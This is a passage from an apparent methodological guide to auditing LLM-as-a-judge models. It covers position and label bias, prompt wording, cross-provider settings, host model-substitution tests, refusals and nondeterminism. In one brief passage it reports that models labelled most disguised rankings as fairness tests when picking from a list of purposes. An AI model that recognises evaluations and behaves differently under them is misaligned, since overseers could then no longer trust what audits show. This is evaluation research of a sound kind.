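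*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore recommends reporting "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the method and the access, not as proof of clean training data. Fresh items are a better safeguard. *RewardBench 2* (2025) uses unseen prompts written by people instead of prompts from well-known benchmarks. An auditor can also give every judge some older public items and some written after the newest judge's training ended. If one judge beats the others only on the old items, memorization is a likely explanation. However, the audit sends every item to every provider, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that questions users send to a model can end up in later training data, so new items may not stay unseen.

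### Items from the judge's own provider

Excluding responses from a judge's own provider would remove too many items and leave each judge with a different set. Han and Kim kept these items and measured how much each judge favoured its own provider. For each provider's systems, they computed how far the judge's average score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie, 0 for a loss) exceeded the human average, then compared the judge's own provider with the others. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite favoured its own provider by 0.19 and Claude Opus 5.5 by 0.17, while Claude Haiku 4.5 marked its own provider's systems down by 0.14. Correcting every judge for favouring its own provider would have moved Haiku's scores in the wrong direction. The auditor should label each item by provider and include enough pairs in which neither response comes from a judge's provider.

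The judges under test shouldn't write the requests. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that Gemini, GPT and Claude models favoured their own translations even when people had written the source texts. When the models also wrote the source texts, the bias was strongest on texts that closely resembled one another.

### A development set and a final set

Auditors try out prompts, parsers and thresholds before the main run, and these trials need items separate from those in the main run. Suppose an auditor tests ten prompts on 100 items, and each prompt has a true agreement of 70% with the labels. If their errors are independent, the best one will score about 77% by luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied software that repeatedly revises a system and keeps the version with the best score. Estimates of the improvement from 128 separate items were biased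 by no more than 0.1 points, although a single estimate was typically off by about five points.

Han and Kim set aside 1,000 comparisons for development and used the other 4,000 only for results. The same request appearing on both sides can undermine such a split, so the auditor should group repeated requests before dividing the items. In Han and Kim's sample, only 39 of the 5,000 comparisons had a request that occurred more than once. Zhu and Zhang, however, discarded a whole round because 40 of 80 tasks contained identical solutions.

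### Choosing fewer items

If the budget doesn't cover the full set, the auditor can look for a smaller one that carries most of the information. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) compares two rules for choosing a few benchmarks from many. The entropy rule selects benchmarks whose results are hard to predict from those already chosen. The mutual information rule selects benchmarks whose results reveal the most about those left out. The researchers then raised some models' scores on one benchmark to imitate the effect of leaked questions. On a collection of benchmarks for text search and similar tasks, the entropy rule put the contaminated benchmark among its first five choices in 90% of trials. The mutual information rule usually ranked it lower, but not on every collection.

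For individual items, unequal sampling is simpler. Suppose two pilot judges agree on 800 items and disagree on 200. The auditor can use all 200 and a random 100 of the 800, and count each of those 100 eight times. The weighted result still estimates the figure for all 1,000 items, because every item had a known chance of selection.

If you keep only the items that one judge got wrong, the other items have no chance of being selected, and weighting can't correct for that. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four datasets and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The ranking changed depending on which model was used as the filter, and scores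 fell most for models built on the same base as the filter.

The remaining questions also included too many on which annotators disagreed. Wrong labels would accumulate in the same way. Suppose 50 of 1,000 two-way labels are wrong, and a judge gives the right verdict 90% of the time. It will contradict 95 correct labels and 45 wrong ones. If an auditor keeps only those 140 items, a judge will need to give the wrong verdict to score on almost a third of them.

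## How can prompt wording and answer format be kept from deciding the result?

Writing a judge prompt involves arbitrary choices, such as which response comes first, what the options are called, and how the instructions are worded. An auditor can try both response orders so that their effects cancel. Nobody can try every wording, so the auditor has to measure how much the result changes with wording and report that alongside the result.

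### Response order

Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on 100 items and sees each item in both orders.

| What the judge does | Items |
|---|---|
| Picks X both times | 30 |
| Picks Y both times | 20 |
| Picks whichever response comes first | 40 |
| Picks whichever response comes second | 10 |

X wins 70% of the comparisons (30 + 40) when it is always first and 40% (30 + 10) when Y is always first. The usual remedies produce three different answers.

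| Rule | X's win rate |
|---|---|
| Random order, one call per item | 55% on average |
| Both orders, a conflict is a tie and counts as half a win | 55% |
| Both orders, a conflict is a tie and ties drop out | 60% |
| Both orders, the average of the two readings decides | 65% |

The last row requires a judge that returns a score or a probability instead of only a letter. If the judge gives X a 90% chance of being better when X comes first and 30% when X comes second, the average is 60% and X wins the item. The example assumes that X wins 35 of the 50 conflicting items this way.

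Random order needs only one call per item, but it decides each of the 50 conflicting items by chance, which adds a standard error of 3.5 points here. All judges should at least get the same random order. Counting a conflict as a tie avoids this randomness but makes a judge with strong position bias look like one that often declares ties. Averaging keeps information about which answer the judge favours, provided its probabilities are meaningful. For most audits I would favour running both orders and publishing the counts of consistent wins, consistent losses, conflicts and declared ties, so that readers can apply whichever rule they prefer.

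The rule for scoring split votes can affect the result more than the setting being tested. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) lowered the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B from 1 to 0 and let four calls vote on each item, using two prompt wordings with the responses in both orders. The share of votes that split two to two rose from 19% to 39%. Accuracy fell by 1.9 points if a split counted as no answer and rose by 8.0 if a coin flip decided it. Neither change is distinguishable from zero, but the 9.84-point gap between them is half the increase in split votes. In five sets of such votes at temperature 0, the judge had picked whichever response came first in all four calls in 905 of 929 splits.

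A calculation based on their model shows why this happens. Suppose a judge picks the correct answer 60% of the time in either order. At least three of its four votes will be correct on 47.5% of items. Now suppose it always picks the correct answer when that answer comes first, but only 20% of the time when it comes second. Its average accuracy is still 60%, but it gets at least three correct votes on only 36% of items. If a coin flip breaks 2–2 ties, however, the biased judge's accuracy is 68%, compared with 65% for the judge without position bias.

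A fixed order can also ruin the measure itself. The standard loader for using RewardBench with judges that write out a verdict puts every correct answer in slot A, as Norman and colleagues explain. The reference label is then A on every item. If a judge answers A on a share *q* of the items, its observed agreement is *q*, and so is the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{q - q}{1 - q} = 0$$

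Every imperfect judge gets a kappa of zero, however good it is, and for a perfect judge the formula is undefined. Norman and colleagues obtained the kappas reported earlier by randomising the order for each item, as the benchmark's official script does.

Raw agreement gives a perfect score to a judge that always answers A. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) describe this mistake in the first version of their benchmark, which they withdrew. That version put the correct candidate first in every pair, and most judges earned a perfect score for consistency. An auditor can catch this before the first paid call by computing the score of a judge that always answers A.

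### Label names

In a pairwise prompt, the letter A is both a label and a position, so swapping the responses cancels both effects together. A pointwise prompt has only the label effect, but that can distort the result just as much. Zhu and Zhang asked a judge whether arithmetic solutions were correct and recorded the probabilities it gave to the letters A and B. When they repeated the requests with the meanings of the letters reversed, the typical probability changed by only 0.023, but the rankings of the four solutions to each task correlated at −0.63 with the earlier ones. The judge had used the two letters about equally often (734 and 760 times), so counting its answers would not have revealed the problem.

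Their remedy is to ask every question twice, once with A meaning "correct" and once with B. The auditor converts each probability into the log odds that the solution is correct, and calls the two readings $z^{(+)}$ and $z^{(-)}$. Then

$$z_{\text{sym}} = \frac{z^{(+)} + z^{(-)}}{2} \qquad\qquad b_{\text{map}} = \frac{z^{(+)} - z^{(-)}}{2}$$

The corrected reading is the average of the two readings, and the label bias is half their difference. For example, if the readings are 2.0 and 1.0, which correspond to probabilities of 88% and 73%, the corrected reading is 1.5, or 82%, and the bias is 0.5.

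A bias of the same size for every solution would not change the ranking. But if solution *i* has its own bias $b_i$, its reading is $s_i + b_i$ under one labelling and $s_i - b_i$ under the other. When the underlying readings $s_i$ are nearly equal, as they were for most of these tasks, the solution with the largest bias ranks first under one labelling and last under the other, which would produce a negative correlation between the two sets of readings. The median bias was +0.53 for correct solutions and −0.25 for wrong ones, so one labelling exaggerated the difference between correct and wrong solutions, and the other shrank it.

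In a later run, the bias still had a median of 0.31 over 1,496 pairs of readings but no longer affected the corrected scores. The method removes only the part of the bias that changes sign when the labels are reversed. It also needs token probabilities, which most providers in Norman and colleagues' study don't expose. An auditor who has only the verdicts can still reverse the labels and count how many verdicts change.

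### The wording of the instructions

When Sunkavalli paraphrased the scoring guide, the order of the judges by severity held up better in Portuguese than in English. Eleven judges form 55 pairs, so the Kendall's taus of 0.89 and 0.56 mean that about three pairs swapped order in Portuguese and twelve in English. I doubt that language explains all of the difference. The English test apparently used the first of the four essay sets, where nine of the eleven judges had differed in severity by no more than 7% of the scale, so a small shift was enough to reorder them. The gap between the harshest and the most lenient judge changed less than the order did, from 33% to 26% of the scale.

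*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that switching between two equivalent prompts changed the majority pairwise verdict in 5 of 20 cases. Each case had 20 calls per prompt, and the majority can change by chance when verdicts are almost evenly split.

JudgeSense gives each judge the same item four times, twice under each of two wordings. To isolate the effect of rewording, it subtracts the agreement between repeats of the same wording from the agreement between the two wordings. The benchmark has 880 items and covers 25 judges. The table excludes results where a judge gave the same answer to identical requests less than 90% of the time.

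| Task | Possible answers | Mean change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Better of two responses | A or B | −4.5 points |
| More relevant of two passages | A or B | −3.4 points |

Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks. However, seven of the judges came from one company, and when Bellibatlu and colleagues accounted for judges sharing a developer, only the first two effects clearly exceeded two points. The judges included no OpenAI model.

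These figures assume that both wordings in a pair mean the same thing. In one pair, the first wording tells the judge to decide whether a statement is "factually correct" and the second whether it is "accurate", and some readers would distinguish the two. A program checked that both instructions in a pair used the same labels with the same meaning, but no person rated the forty pairs for equivalence. In the withdrawn version, one instruction reversed the question, which made every judge look unstable.

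### One rule among many

Judges that check responses against a policy often get the whole policy in one prompt. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tests how this affects judgments on individual rules. The study used 57 rules from OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Six judges assessed 500 conversations against each rule alone and against all 57 together.

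Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules got significantly different verdicts when the judge saw them together instead of one at a time, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin is generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw the rule among the others. All six judges were also less likely to find a violation of a rule against pursuing goals other than the assigned ones when they saw it among the others.

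The change was in how the judges interpreted each rule, not in how they combined their verdicts. When they had to list a verdict for every rule before the overall one, the overall verdict almost always followed from the list.

Liao and colleagues also report that the share of conversations with contradictory verdicts grew from 10–30% with two rules to 40–80% with 57. Part of that growth may come from the larger number of checks, because they count a conversation as a violation if any of the separate checks flags it. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, independently of the others, 57 checks would flag 44% of them. The comparison of single rules doesn't have this problem.

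Leniency isn't always an error. On the paper's website, Liao and colleagues show a chatbot urging a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B labelled this encouragement of illegal behaviour when given only that rule, and safe advice when given all 57 rules. People might disagree about which verdict is right. The study has no correct labels, so it shows that the number of rules changes verdicts, but not which number gives better ones. The auditor should therefore test a judge with the same number of rules per call as it will have in use.

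### Scale, reasons and output syntax

The coherence task lost the most agreement in JudgeSense, and most of the extra loss came from its five-point scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to high (4 or 5) and low, the loss shrank from 18.1 points to 7.4. Most of the changed ratings had moved by only one point on the scale. A coarser scale gives more consistent ratings, but it can't distinguish between two responses that both count as high.

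*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Overall, judges agreed most with people on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, although the pattern varied by benchmark. A scale with five or six steps, each with a description, is a reasonable default.

A language model writes from left to right, so its reasons can affect its verdict only if they come first. They may then improve the verdict or simply change it. When Feng and colleagues let Gemma 4 31B reason before answering in a test on 32 items, the chance that two identical requests got different verdicts rose from 1% to 9%, even though the verdicts seemed to become more accurate. All judges in a comparison should therefore give their reasons in the same place.

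Whether the parser finds a verdict depends on the output syntax. Feng and colleagues could not use 82% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers on JudgeBench because they did not follow the required format. In Sunkavalli's study, the same model returned readable scores every time. An auditor who counts unreadable answers as errors or ties will blame the judge for a mismatch between prompt, model and parser. Unreadable answers need their own column in the results, separate from refusals.

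### When the audit's construction rivals the effect

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) examined several of these choices in one study, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five models, varying the names to signal race and gender. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them singly but penalised some of them in side-by-side rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

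In the rankings, being listed first gave an advantage of 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. The difference between the two could be zero. The two effects can fairly be called comparable, but the claim in the paper's abstract is stronger: that verdicts reflect the audit's construction more than demographic bias.

When Black and White applicants had the same applications, changing the wording lowered the ratings of Black applicants relative to White ones by only 0.01 points. The drop was 0.32 points in a part of the study where the two groups had different applications, but the Black applicants' were weaker to begin with. Asking for the decision as a function call, a structured output that another program can execute, made no detectable difference to the comparisons either.

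The answer format changed one result completely. Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some of their rankings by varying the quality of the applications, then asked the models what the request had been for. When the models chose from a list of possible purposes, they called 70% of the disguised rankings fairness tests, along with 74% of the rankings that contained no demographic contrast. When they answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias in only 2% of cases.

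### One prompt for all judges, or one for each?

The best argument for giving every model the same prompt is that it limits the auditor's influence. An auditor who knows one provider's models well will write better prompts for them, perhaps without noticing, and a provider that submits its own prompt may have spent weeks on it. Tuning prompts for each model favors those that did well on the development set by luck. Using the same prompt also shows teams what to expect if they switch models but keep their prompt.

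A common prompt is never neutral, because somebody wrote it while looking at some model's output. The clearest evidence comes from Liao and colleagues, who compared a plain prompt with one that made the judge fill in a verdict for every rule. The stricter prompt reduced contradictions for Olmo-3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased them for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Claude Haiku 5.5. Using either prompt for every judge would have favoured some of them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* argues that an audit really tests a model and prompt together, and companies that use judges do adjust the prompt to the model. Norman and colleagues gave all 21 judges the same template, and they caution that a different one might change their findings on bias.

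I think auditors can reasonably use a common prompt to compare models under the same conditions, or tuned prompts to find out how good a judge each model can become. If the audit includes tuning, every judge should get the same number of candidate prompts and the same development items. An auditor who runs every judge with several wordings can answer both questions from one set of calls.

### Crossing judges with wordings

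In this invented example, two judges each use three wordings, and the cells give their agreement with the reference labels in percent.

| Judge | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 78 | 70 | 71 | 73 |
| Q | 72 | 75 | 75 | 74 |

An auditor who used only wording 1 would report that P leads by six points. Q leads by one point when scores are averaged over the wordings. If the auditor gives each judge its best wording, P leads again, by 78 to 75, provided the advantage persists on new items.

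To measure how far the comparison depends on the wording, the auditor can split each cell into parts:

$$y_{jk} = \mu + \alpha_j + \beta_k + (\alpha\beta)_{jk}$$

Here μ is the overall mean, α is how much better judge *j* does than average, and β is how much easier wording *k* is for all judges. The last term is the judge-by-wording effect, which is what remains. For P with wording 1 it is 78 − 73 − 75 + 73.5 = 3.5 points. Over the whole table its standard deviation σ is 4.3 points, and with *K* wordings it gives the difference between two judges' means a standard error of

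$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{K}} = 4.3 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{3}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

so Q's lead of one point means nothing. With six wordings and the same σ, the standard error would be 2.5 points. The uncertainty from the choice of items comes on top.

Random variation between calls inflates such estimates, because two wordings will give slightly different results even if the judge treats them alike. Feng and colleagues work out the size of the error for a design with *K* wordings, both orders and *R* repeated calls. They measure a judge's sensitivity to wording as the average squared distance between its distribution of verdicts under each wording and its overall distribution. Without a correction, this is too large by

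$$\frac{K-1}{2KR}\,U_{\text{call}}$$

where $U_{\text{call}}$ is the chance that two identical requests get different verdicts. With six wordings and four calls, Qwen3.6 at first looked more sensitive to wording than Gemma 3 (0.025 against 0.019). After the correction the order reversed, to 0.005 against 0.018. By the formula, Qwen must have contradicted itself on about 19% of identical requests, and Gemma on under 2%. The reversal is well supported for the 50 items in the test but less certain for others.

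Subtracting repeat agreement, as JudgeSense does, can make a noisy judge look less sensitive to rewording, because its repeat agreement is already low. When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran inside an agent program instead of through direct calls, its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The apparent effect of rewording then shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4, although the judge had become less consistent in every respect. An auditor should report both agreement rates alongside the difference.

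Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the effect of wording and can increase it. If a judge picks A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another, at temperature zero it may always pick A under the first and always B under the second. In Feng and colleagues' test, Qwen's answers became almost perfectly repeatable at that setting, but its corrected sensitivity to wording rose nearly fivefold.

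A workable design has five steps:

1. Have more than one person write about six wordings, and ask people who haven't seen any results whether they all request the same judgment.
2. Run the full set of items in both orders with one of the wordings, chosen in advance.
3. Draw a random subset of perhaps 100 items, and run every judge on it with all six wordings, in both orders, at least twice. This takes 2,400 calls per judge.
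4. Give every wording the same items. JudgeSense used only two of its five instructions on each item, so it can't show which instruction works best.
5. Report each judge's mean and range over the wordings, the judge-by-wording standard deviation after removing call noise, and the number of pairs of judges that change places.

If the judge-by-wording effect is small compared with the gaps between judges, the auditor can report the results from the full set unchanged. Otherwise the auditor should report averages over the wordings or state that the ranking holds for one prompt only. Bellibatlu and colleagues object that studies with many prompts are hard to compare because each uses different prompts, and they prefer a fixed, published set. Taking some of the wordings from such a set would address that objection.

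If the auditor changes the prompt after these tests, the auditor has to rerun all of them, including those for order. Feng and colleagues compared six paraphrased prompts for Qwen with six that contained worked examples. The examples cut Qwen's measured sensitivity to wording from 0.0034 to 0.0001, but its sensitivity to response order rose from 0.098 to 0.167.

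## How can judges from different providers be run on equal terms?

After settling on the prompt, the auditor still has to choose the settings, and "equal terms" can mean two things. The auditor can run every judge as an ordinary user would, with the provider's default temperature, reasoning and limits. A team that will use a judge without changing its settings needs this kind of audit. The auditor can instead make the settings as similar as the providers allow, which helps to explain why one judge does better than another.

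The two can rank the same judges differently. In this invented example, judge P reasons before answering by default, and judge Q does so only when asked. The cells show percent agreement with the reference labels.

| Judge | Provider's default | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 71 | 80 |
| Q | 75 | 75 | 82 |

P leads by five points when both judges run at their defaults. Q leads by four points if neither judge reasons, and by two if both do. All three comparisons are sensible. An auditor who compared P without reasoning to Q with reasoning would find an 11-point gap, which doesn't show how the judges compare either at their defaults or with the same reasoning setting.

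### Settings that don't line up

Han and Kim used these settings for their five judges:

| Judge | Temperature | Reasoning | Output limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not supported | Adaptive, low effort | 5,120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Not supported | Between tool calls, low effort | 1,024 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | Off | 1,024 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Not supported | Off | 1,024 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0 | Minimal | 5,120 |

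The judges were not all run on default settings, and their settings were not matched either. Even the two judges set to "low effort" may have worked differently. Sonnet's setting seems to allow reasoning between tool calls, but Sonnet had no tools, so it may not have reasoned at all. The token counts that Han and Kim released with the verdicts should show whether it did. The unequal output limits probably did little harm, since no judge gave more than four unreadable answers.

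The mixed settings also leave Luna's poor result unexplained. Luna and Haiku both ran with reasoning off, and Haiku was one of the two best judges, but Luna may depend more on reasoning. Rerunning Luna on 500 comparisons, with low-effort reasoning and both response orders, would take 1,000 calls. This would probably cost a few dollars, since all the judging in the study cost about $157 for some 60,000 responses.

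Norman and colleagues tried to give the judges matched settings. They suppressed reasoning, in part to keep it from using up the output limit before the verdict. The settings didn't fully match, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a reasoning budget of 128 tokens, and the configuration table lists no suppression for MiniMax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B.

The reasoning settings may have affected the ranking on JudgeBench, where many items require calculation. GPT-oss rose from 12th on MT-Bench to 6th on JudgeBench, much as MiniMax did, while DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning off, fell from 3rd to 13th. Kimi K2.5 doesn't fit this pattern, since it rose from 6th to 4th with reasoning off. Still, part of MiniMax's rise may be due to its reasoning setting. Norman and colleagues make no claims about how these judges perform with reasoning on.

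Some settings can't be matched across providers. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, reports in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that its own service enforces a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons. An auditor using that service can therefore set the temperature to 0 only with reasoning turned off.

The auditor should choose default or matched settings for the main comparison according to the audit's question, and run the other configuration on a random subset of items. In a comparison of defaults, requests should include only the optional settings that the task needs. In a matched comparison, running each judge at two reasoning levels is better than assuming that "low" means the same thing for every provider. Reporting the tokens used at each level lets readers compare judges at similar levels of token use.

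### Checking that a setting has an effect

A provider's documentation isn't enough to establish what a setting does. Zhu and Zhang spent 270 calls testing the services they planned to use, and the behaviour contradicted the documentation four times:

- One service rejected requests that contained a random seed, although its documentation promised to ignore the field.
- A documented response format met with the same rejection instead of being ignored.
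- A supposedly hard limit on output length had no effect, and an answer ran to 39 times the limit because the model was reasoning by default.
- A field that should have contained information came back empty.

Another service refused temperature 0 and accepted only 0.6.

The auditor's own software can also lose a setting. In one of Zhu and Zhang's runs, the software left the instruction to switch off reasoning out of the requests it sent. All 100 requests got responses, but every response hit the output limit before giving a verdict. A log of the settings passed to the software would have looked correct, so the auditor needs to save each request exactly as sent.

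Hosts can ignore settings too. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tested 36 endpoints (addresses at which a host serves a model) for two open-weight models, and six of them ignored the temperature. Their probe sent 20 prompts at temperatures 0 and 1 and compared the first 16 tokens of the answers. Similar probes work for other settings:

| Setting | Probe | Sign that it works |
|---|---|---|
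| Temperature | The same 20 prompts, several times each at 0 and at 1 | Answers vary clearly more at 1 |
| Reasoning | A hard item with reasoning off and at a high level | The reported number of reasoning tokens falls to zero when it is off |
| Output limit | A request for a long essay with a limit of 50 tokens | The answer stops at the limit, and the response gives length as the reason |
| Context length | The longest item, with a code word at the start and a question about it at the end | The answer contains the code word |
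| System prompt | A one-word request | The reported input length is close to what the auditor sent |
| Unknown fields | A request with an invented setting | An error message; without one, the host may also drop misspelled settings |

The auditor should repeat these probes for every combination of model and host, because a field that works for one model may fail for another on the same service. During the main run, the auditor should also log the model name in each response, the token counts and why the answer ended.

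### One model, several hosts

Many companies can serve the same open-weight judge model, and they can differ in how they serve it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists the choice of API provider among the reasons why two scores on the same benchmark are difficult to compare.

Hosts of the same model may store its weights at different levels of precision. Using fewer bits per number (*quantization*) makes the model cheaper to run but may change its answers. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. Six used an 8-bit format or a faster "Turbo" version, and they scored lower than the 13 reference endpoints, by 5.5 points on one set of mathematics problems and 9 points on another. The gap between the best and worst endpoints on the second set was 9.5 points in the paper's table but 12.5 in its abstract. These scores measure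 problem solving, and a judge that only has to choose between two answers may lose less accuracy.

*compar:IA* (2026), the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some hosts may serve lower-precision versions of models without saying so, notably through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts.

The second difference is the software around the model. A *chat template* turns the messages in a request into the single text that the model reads, and an outdated template can change the model's behaviour. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the project behind the widely used server program vLLM, recommends specific template updates for Kimi K2 after problems with its tool calls. Hosts may also add a system prompt. Mei and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which changing the program that runs the model changed its outputs, even with the same weights and settings.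 *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) describes such an experiment with five server programs and five open-weight models.

Third, providers can differ in the limits they set. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that context length, supported settings and error messages varied more between hosts than list prices did. If a host's context limit is too short for the longest items, the judge can fail on those items while appearing normal on the rest.

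Moonshot also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts of its models. It has a commercial interest in that finding, but it attributes many of the anomalies users reported to wrong settings rather than bad hosts.

Norman and colleagues ran seven open-weight judges through one host, Fireworks. Host differences therefore don't affect comparisons among those seven, but they can still affect comparisons with the closed models. An auditor can measure this effect by running one open-weight judge through two hosts on the same 200 items. If verdicts differ between the hosts no more often than between two runs on one host, the choice of host probably matters little for that judge. An auditor using a router such as OpenRouter should fix the host in advance so that all items go to the same company.

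### Is the host running the model it names?

A host can also save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. If the weights are public, the auditor can test for this by running the named model locally and measuring how well the host's answers fit it. Mei and colleagues compute a score for each answer:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token *t*, which is high when the named model gives that token a low probability. $H_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the surprisal expected at that point. Answers from the named model should have scores near zero, while another model's answers may contain tokens that raise the score.

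An honest host may use an unusual temperature, which shifts all the scores together. The method therefore finds the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch are centred on zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. The host fails the test if this count is higher than the named model produces when run locally under a range of legitimate settings.

With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 ordinary endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When another model supplied 10% of the answers, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. One audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

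A host can pass the test while running an altered model. The test almost never flagged endpoints with 4-bit weights when the answers were short. In one set-up with long answers, it detected an older release of the same model at most 7% of the time, even when that release supplied a quarter of the answers. A host can also fail without committing fraud. The test flagged one that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. *DiFR* (2025), which checked five public Llama 3.1 8B services, similarly warns that a different chat template could look like degraded service.

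Other tests compare the host's answers with samples from a local copy of the model, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. They designed their queries to resemble normal use, so that a host can't easily recognise the test and behave well only during it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies this kind of evasion, among other attacks.

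A substitute model distorts an audit more when it handles a larger share of requests. Suppose the named judge agrees with the reference labels on 80% of items and the substitute on 60%. If the substitute handles a random 10% of requests, measured agreement falls to 78%, which matters only when the judges being compared have similar agreement rates. If it handles every request, measured agreement falls to 60%.

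Nobody outside the provider has a closed model's weights. *KBF* (2026) tests resellers by comparing their answers with the official service's answers to questions at the edge of the model's knowledge. It uses questions that the official service answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined three unofficial resellers and found evidence that some of their endpoints did not serve the model they claimed to, so an audit of closed judges should use the official service or an authorised cloud company. This still relies on trust, because there is no outside reference to check the official service against.

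### Missing verdicts

A request can fail to produce a verdict because the judge refuses, the answer hits the output limit, the parser can't read the answer, or the connection fails. The auditor should count these cases separately for each judge and set the rules for repeating requests before the run. Resending a request after a connection failure is safe. Repeating refusals or unreadable answers until a verdict appears gives some judges extra attempts, and may still not produce one. In one of Zhu and Zhang's tests, a DeepSeek model returned the same wrongly formatted answer to one item all ten times.

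Truncation is easier to prevent. Providers generally charge for the tokens a model produces, not for the maximum it is allowed, so the auditor can set a generous output limit for every judge. The limits can differ as long as they rarely cut off an answer. When answers are cut off, the missing verdicts probably won't be a random sample, since difficult items may need longer explanations.

Claude Opus 5.5's 76 refusals in Han and Kim's study weren't random. Random refusals would have affected about 60 of the 4,000 comparisons, but no judge lacked a final verdict on more than 29. It follows from the published counts that Opus refused at least 19 comparisons in both response orders, so the content of the comparisons must have played a part.

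The auditor can calculate how much missing verdicts could matter without knowing what they would have been. If *k* of *n* requests produced a verdict that agrees with the reference label, and *m* produced none, then

$$\frac{k}{n} \le \text{agreement over all requests} \le \frac{k+m}{n}$$

The range is *m*/*n* wide, where *m* is the number of missing verdicts and *n* is the number of requests. With 76 missing verdicts in 10,000 requests, the width is 0.76 percentage points. In a comparison with Sonnet, which refused 39 requests, the uncertainty in the difference is at most 1.15 points.

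But suppose all 76 refusals fell in one stratum of 400 requests about dangerous subjects. If the judge agreed with the labels on 259 of the 324 requests it answered, its agreement on those would be 80%, but its agreement on all 400 could be anywhere from 65% to 84%, a range of 19 points. The auditor should therefore calculate these bounds for each stratum and each evaluated system. In a safety test, a judge may refuse mainly when a response contains harmful instructions, and leaving out those responses would make the system that wrote them look safer.

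## Will the same judge give the same verdict tomorrow?

A judge model may give a different answer when it receives the same request again. Some of this variation is intended, because a temperature above 0 makes the model choose words partly at random. At temperature 0 the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical answers, but on hosted models they often don't. An auditor has to know how much verdicts ordinarily vary before attributing a changed verdict to a new version of the judge.

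### Why temperature 0 is not enough

The AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Many engineers had blamed parallel processors that finish their work in a random order. But repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gives exactly the same result each time. The variation comes from other people's requests:

1. To save time, a server processes requests from many users together, in a batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.
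2. The software splits long sums into parts, and the best way to split them depends on the batch size.
3. Computers round after each addition, so a different split can give a slightly different total.
4. If two tokens have almost the same score, the small difference can change which of them comes first.
5. The model reads its own earlier words, so everything it writes after that point can change too.

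The third and fourth steps are easy to reproduce by hand. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits after each addition, and the scores of labels A and B are each the sum of three numbers.

| Order of addition | A: 1,230 + 4 + 4 | B: 1,220 + 6 + 6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1,238 | 1,232 | A |
| Left to right | 1,230 | 1,240 | B |
| Small numbers first | 1,240 | 1,230 | A |

Real chips keep more digits, so the differences are far smaller and matter only when two tokens are nearly tied, but near-ties are common over a long answer. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". The most common text appeared 78 times, so two runs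 picked at random would match in full less than 8% of the time.

A judge that writes an explanation before its verdict has hundreds of points at which a near-tie between possible next tokens can change the verdict, while a judge that replies with a single letter has only one. However, two different explanations often lead to the same letter.

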